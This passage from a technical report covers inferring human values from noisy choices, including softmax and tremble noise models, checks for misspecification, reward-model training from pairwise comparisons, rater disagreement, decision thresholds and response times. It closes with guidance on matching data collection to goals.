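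Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise the proof for assuming that a single reward fits best and for not establishing whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because doubling every reward creates a large distance without changing the ranking of policies. This objection matters less to an observer who wants to compare the size of different people's preferences, because doubling one person's rewards would make that comparison wrong.

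### The alternative of assuming optimality

An observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal needs no noise curve and infers less about the value gaps, but any mistake by the demonstrator makes even that inference wrong. If the demonstrator takes A 705 times, B 260 times and C 35 times, this observer must conclude that all three are equally good. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside trivial cases, the optimality model tolerates no misspecification.

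An observer would probably treat the rarer choices as slips and assume that the most frequent action is best. If that assumption is true, an observer who assumes softmax choice also identifies the best action. The softmax model therefore adds no risk for someone who only wants to know which action is best.

The added risk comes from relying on the estimated sizes of the value gaps. In the example with frequencies of 70% and 99%, suppose the noise is normal but the observer assumes softmax. When choosing between B and a gamble on A and C, the observer chooses wrongly only if the gamble's chance of A is between 77% and 82%, and loses at most 4% of the A–C gap. An observer who knows only that A is best has no basis for choosing unless the gamble is certain to give A.

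Trembles are more dangerous. If 2% of the demonstrator's choices are random, B's value may be almost as high as A's, and the observer could lose up to 18% of an A–C gap that may be very large. Assumed sizes are therefore most useful when errors are fairly common and riskiest when they are rare.

### Signs of a wrong model

An observer with access to two known gaps can check the shape of the noise curve. Suppose the demonstrator picks the better option 84.1% of the time when the gap is 1. When the gap is 3, the three noise models predict very different numbers of errors in 3,000 choices:

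| Noise | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| Normal | 4 |
| Softmax | 20 |
| Softmax, plus 2% trembles | 47 |

Fewer errors at the larger gap than softmax predicts suggest noise with thinner tails, while more errors suggest trembles or a mixture of careful and careless choices. Even without knowing the gaps, the observer can check whether the log-ratios of choice frequencies sum to zero around a loop of options, as softmax implies.

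A β fitted under one known reward should also fit choices made under another. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the fitted β hardly varied between rewards for short-sighted people but varied much more for optimistic people, whose choices the softmax model described badly.

The order of choices can also suggest that the noise model is wrong. A softmax demonstrator who picks B 27% of the time overall should also pick B 27% of the time immediately after picking B. A much higher share suggests habit or memory. If the estimated gaps differ between the first and second halves of the record by more than chance would explain, the demonstrator may have changed preferences or may still have been learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the softmax rule is not itself a model of learning, and also assumes that the learner's estimates approach the true values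 over time.

A model can pass all these tests and still give the wrong reward. When Ghosal and colleagues made their simulated people extremely short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1, the softmax model fitted the behaviour almost perfectly and β was stable. The inferred reward was still worse than what an observer who knew the bias could recover, because nearly all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well. An observer can detect this problem without knowing the true reward by checking whether very different rewards fit the choices almost as well as the best one.

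## Choosing human data for learning values

Anyone planning to collect data can avoid many problems by starting from its purpose, because checks on the finished record can't change what it contains.

If a machine will repeat a task, such as tying surgical knots, under the same conditions, expert demonstrations are the better choice. The sizes of preferences matter when the machine has to make tradeoffs that the demonstrators never faced, such as an hour of a surgeon's time against a slightly higher risk of infection. Language models often have to make such tradeoffs, and most of their developers' data consists of comparisons between two responses.

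### What disagreement reveals

Developers usually use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives every response a score r. The standard training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule with two options and β = 1:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

If four of five raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(4/1), or 1.39. If three of five do, the gap is log(3/2), or 0.41. The reward model therefore learns the size of the gap from how much the raters disagree.

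When all raters prefer the same option in a pair, their choices set no upper limit on the value gap between the two options. The training loss for that pair is log(1 + exp(−gap)), which falls from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and keeps falling as the gap grows. The final size of the gap depends on when the developer stops training, any penalty for large scores, and what the network learns from other pairs.

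Majority voting creates the same problem when raters disagree, because it gives votes of 3–2 and 5–0 the same label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each response. The labels come from four public datasets, each with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons and several annotations per comparison. With a soft label of 0.8, the loss has a minimum at a gap of 1.39.

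Most datasets have only one label per pair, but a reward model can still learn the size of preferences by generalising across similar pairs. If raters prefer the version without a typo in 950 of 1,000 different pairs, the model can infer a gap of about 2.9. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary training relies entirely on this generalisation to learn how strong preferences are.

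Collecting more labels does not always reveal how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns about the same value to both corrections. Choice frequencies show how easily raters can tell which response is better, which is a poor measure of how much the difference matters.

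### Noise or taste

So far, this report has treated disagreement as noise around a shared preference, but raters may also want different things. Suppose 75 of 100 people strongly prefer A and 25 strongly prefer B. A reward model trained on their pooled answers learns a gap of log(75/25), or about 1.1, which is a weak preference for A that none of the 100 people has.

The pooled gap can even favour the option that is worse for the group. Suppose the 75 people value A by 3 more than B, the other 25 value B by 12 more than A, and β is 1 for everyone. About 71% of answers favour A, which gives a pooled gap of 0.9. But the gains add up to 225 for A and 300 for B, so B is better for the group, if it makes sense to add up different people's gaps at all.

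Differences in taste seem common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that when several people rate the same response, their ratings often form separate clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering a little around an average. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested learned well from crowd-sourced comparisons. The researchers suspect the labels mixed distinct preferences, but they did not test this.

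Asking each person the same question twice helps to separate noise in their choices from differences in taste between people. If everyone shares a weak preference for A and picks it 75% of the time, each person has a 62.5% chance (0.75² + 0.25²) of giving the same answer twice. If instead 75% of people strongly prefer A, 25% strongly prefer B, and each picks their favourite 99% of the time, that chance is 98%. A gets about 75% of the answers in both cases. Even 20 people would usually be enough to tell the cases apart, since we would expect 12 or 13 of them to repeat their answer in the first case and 19 or 20 in the second.

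Real raters can be quite inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions. The model had used personal information about the participant in one answer but not in the other. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Implied share for the preferred response | Implied log-ratio |
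|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 58.6% (17 of 29) | 71% | 0.9 |
| Much better | 73.9% (34 of 46) | 85% | 1.7 |
| All | 68.0% (51 of 75) | 80% | 1.4 |

The last two columns are calculated from the formula for repeated answers, p² + (1 − p)², assuming every pair in a row has the same p. They suggest a "much better" preference is about twice the size of a "slightly better" one. This is a rough estimate from ten people, and the difference between 58.6% and 73.9% is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

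Because the "slightly better" answers were inconsistent, the researchers removed them and used only the 291 clear preferences to train and test their model. This makes sense for predicting which answer someone prefers, but to measure how much they prefer it, the researchers would also need the weak preferences, so they could compare small gaps with large ones. The model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences correctly. Even a perfect model would score only about 85% if people choose their preferred answer 85% of the time in such cases.

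Repeating questions can mislead developers if a rater's answers change between sessions for reasons other than random noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions systematically shift a rater's answers. For example, a tired rater might start to favour shorter responses. Developers should spread repeated questions over several sessions and check whether the changed answers mostly shift in one direction.

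### Asking how strong a preference is

Developers can also ask raters how strong their preferences are. Many already do, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to keep only which response won. The developers of the language model Llama 2 used the strength as a margin m in the training loss:

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B-m))}$$

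If a rater scores A at 5 and B at 2, the margin is 3, and the model's gap between them must be 3 points larger to reach the same loss as without the margin. The loss still has no minimum, so the margin widens the gap for strong preferences without determining its size. The developers dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as they scaled up.

Margins also require a number for each level of strength. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the levels equally by default. The repeated answers above are consistent with equal spacing but too few to confirm it.

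An alternative is to ask raters which of two preferences is stronger, as in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025). The two preferences can concern different prompts, so a rater could say that correcting the medical advice matters more than correcting the spelling. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, such comparisons determine a person's values up to the choice of zero point and unit.

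Kaufmann and colleagues build rankings of this kind from other signals of strength. Their method divides comparisons into groups, such as all those by one rater, and ranks each group by the signal. It then trains the reward model to give larger gaps to comparisons that rank higher. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂, the model assigns the ranking "first, then second" a probability of

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

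The 1 represents a dummy comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last and keeps the other gaps positive. A group with a single comparison gives the Bradley–Terry model. The signal only has to rise with the strength of the preference within each group, so we don't need to know how fast it rises.

Agreement among annotators worked best of the three signals tested on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers with four annotations per comparison. It improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and it matched Bradley–Terry's result with about 30% fewer pairs. The raters' stated preference strength added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Response time performed poorly.

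These results show that information about preference strength can help a model learn which response is better. We can't check whether the model also learned the right sizes for the value gaps, because nobody knows the true values behind real comparisons. In simulations with known values, though, the method recovered the relative sizes of the gaps better than Bradley–Terry. Agreement between raters depends on both how strong their preferences are and how much their tastes differ, so a strong preference that divides people would look like a weak one.

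Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The raters reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing between the responses. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Part of this advantage may come from the units, since only the first model had learned from amounts of money.

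Another of their tests is closer to the decisions a developer makes. Raters said which of two language models that differed on three prompts they preferred overall. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 91.67% of the time.

The benefit comes from giving up small improvements to gain large ones. After full training on real data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each case was weighted by the stated amount, the model trained on amounts did better, at 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on matters of style, at 55.6% to 66.7%.

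The raters never had to pay, so the amounts may differ from what they would really give up. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This puts everyone on a common scale, but it erases any real difference in how much people care overall.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Experts who decide under uncertainty can reveal the size of a preference without making any mistakes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack and 1 − c the loss from missing one, with the two losses scaled to sum to 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so treating is better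 when q is above c.

The probability at which the doctor starts to treat therefore shows how bad the doctor considers one mistake relative to the other. A doctor who treats at 10% and above considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This is the same idea as measuring preferences with gambles, except that the gambles arise from treating patients. If the diagnosis were always certain, every doctor would make the same decisions, and we couldn't infer c from any amount of data.

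To estimate c to within ε, the observer needs at least one patient with a probability just below c and one just above it, each within ε. Let p_c be the density of patients around the threshold. The chance that m patients all miss one of these two windows is at most exp(−m·p_c·ε). For the total risk of missing either window to stay below δ, the observer needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

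If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, finding it takes 738 decisions. Halving the error doubles the number of decisions needed, but quadruples the number of choices needed to estimate a log-ratio. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on their formula by more than a constant factor.

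An error of five percentage points matters more when the threshold is low. A threshold of 5% means that a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while 15% means it is 5.7 times as bad.

The method also works for some doctors who decide badly, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can work out the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements, and then needs the same number of decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the number of decisions required grows roughly with 1/ε² and with the complexity of the rules the doctor might be following. The observer also needs an assumption about how these rules relate to each other.

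Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost. A doctor who overestimates every risk would look like one who cares more about missed heart attacks. Their estimator also requires a single threshold that fits every decision. If a doctor with a 10% threshold mistakenly treats one patient with a 2% risk, no threshold fits the whole record, and the observer needs a noise model again.

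Data collectors should therefore include decisions where the right answer is unclear beforehand but the odds are known. A hospital, for example, could record the test results available at each decision and estimate the probabilities from similar patients' outcomes.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices barely differ between products, but customers usually skip a product sooner when they strongly dislike it.

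They use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for two options builds up over time. The balance of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the value gap u, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses one option if the balance reaches a first and the other if it reaches −a first. A more cautious person has a larger a, and so makes slower but more consistent choices.

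In this model, the probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−2au)), which is the softmax rule with β = 2a. The average decision time is (a/u)·tanh(au). If a choice of the better option counts as +1 and the other as −1, the average choice is tanh(au). Dividing the average choice by the average time cancels the tanh term:

$$\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}=\frac{u}{a}$$

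The table shows what this adds when a = 1. The last column follows from the model's formula for how much decision times vary, and assumes that the model is exactly right:

| Value gap u | Picks better option | Average decision time | Choices for a 10% error | The same, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 509 | 433 |
| 1.2 | 91.7% | 0.69 | 228 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 0.39 | 602 | 41 |
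| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 22,028 | 20 |

Doubling the gap from 2.5 to 5 hardly changes the choices but halves the decision time. Decision times therefore help most when preferences are strong, because choices then reveal least about the size of the gap. They add little when preferences are weak, as Li and colleagues also found in their simulations.

They then fitted the model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, and simulated a system that looks for the option a person likes best. In all three datasets, the system chose the wrong option less often when it used response times. Because the simulated people followed the fitted model exactly, this test can't show what happens when real people depart from the model.

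Response times also include time for reading the question and pressing a button. Li and colleagues found that ignoring this extra time made almost no difference to finding the best option, but it matters more for measuring the size of value gaps. If the extra time is 0.3 in the units of the table, an observer who ignores it estimates a gap of 5 as 2.0 and a gap of 1.2 as 0.84. The larger gap then appears 2.4 times the size of the smaller one instead of 4.2 times.

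*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts the method to large datasets where each pair may appear only once. The observer then has to predict the average decision time for each pair, and errors in this prediction distort the estimated gap. The paper's training loss corrects for this by using a preliminary estimate of the gap, such as one based on choices alone.

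For example, suppose the true gap is 2 and the observer overestimates the average time by 10%. Dividing the average choice by the overestimated time gives an estimate of 1.82. With a preliminary estimate of 1.8, the corrected method gives 1.98. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the time and the preliminary estimate, so it is small when both are fairly small.

For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Sawarni and colleagues show that a choice-only method's error grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while their method's error grows only polynomially. They tested their method on a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts, but an existing scoring model supplied the preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. They assume that all users share the same reward, so differences in taste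 remain a problem.

The poor result for response times on MultiPref matters because those times came from real people. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the raters' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, may have obscured the link between response time and preference strength. They compared times only within each rater, so differences in personal speed don't explain the failure. Long texts probably obscure the link further, because reading may take far more time than deciding.

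Response times are most promising for quick choices between simple options, such as snacks or pictures. Even there, response times, like choice frequencies, may reflect how obvious a difference is rather than how important it is. For example, raters can spot a spelling mistake quickly even if it matters little to them.

### Asking people to make mistakes

A developer might ask experts to make mistakes on purpose to learn the size of their preferences, but the result would depend on the instructions. If an expert has to choose wrongly one time in ten, however bad the mistake, the errors are trembles, which carry no information about value gaps.

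The developer could instead ask the expert to make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The expert would then have to judge the value gap, turn it into an error rate, and choose at random at that rate. Only the first step contains information about the expert's values, and the other two add noise. Even if the expert did this perfectly, the observer would need at least 228 choices to recover the judged gap to within 10%, while asking the expert to state it takes one question. The stated gap may be wrong, but the deliberate mistakes would be based on the same wrong judgement.

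The simulations by Chan and colleagues don't support asking people to make deliberate mistakes either. The simulated demonstrators pursued their goals as well as their biases allowed, and the observer knew the bias. Chan and colleagues argue that it's probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally. With staged mistakes, the observer would need a model of how people pretend to be irrational, and a wrong model can be worse than no data. In driving or medicine, the mistakes could also hurt someone.

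A developer who needs more errors can offer options closer in value or allow less time. In the drift-diffusion model, hurrying lowers a and therefore β, so errors become more common but still depend on the value gap. Real time pressure may also cause more trembles. The developer has to estimate β under the same time limit.

The developer can learn about situations that good decisions avoid by starting experts in those situations, preferably in a simulator, and asking them to choose as well as they can.

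### Matching the data to the goal

The right data depends on the goal. Using each kind of data requires an assumption, which the developer can test on a small sample before paying for the rest.

| Goal | Data to collect | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a task under the same conditions | Careful demonstrations by experts in many situations | Does the copy perform as well as the experts in new trials? |
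| Learn which option people prefer | Careful choices, with a majority vote where people share the same taste | Do people give the same answer a few days later? |
| Measure how much one person prefers an option | Repeated choices in which the person picks the better option about 92% of the time, with intermediate options for large gaps | Do log-ratios add up around a loop? Does β, estimated from a known gap, predict choices at another known gap? |
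| Weigh improvements on unrelated tasks | Amounts people would pay, or judgements of which preference is stronger | Do the answers predict choices between whole packages of improvements? |
| Learn what a varied group wants | Several people per question, some of whom answer twice, with each person's answers kept separate | Do people agree with themselves much more often than with each other? |
| Learn how experts weigh two kinds of mistake | Expert decisions with known odds, including many close calls | Does each expert switch at a single threshold? |
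| Measure strong preferences from quick, simple choices | Choices and response times | Do each person's decisions get faster as a known value gap grows? |
| Use existing records from people of mixed skill | Their choices and a justified limit on how much each person loses | Does any reward fit, and does the conclusion survive a looser limit? |
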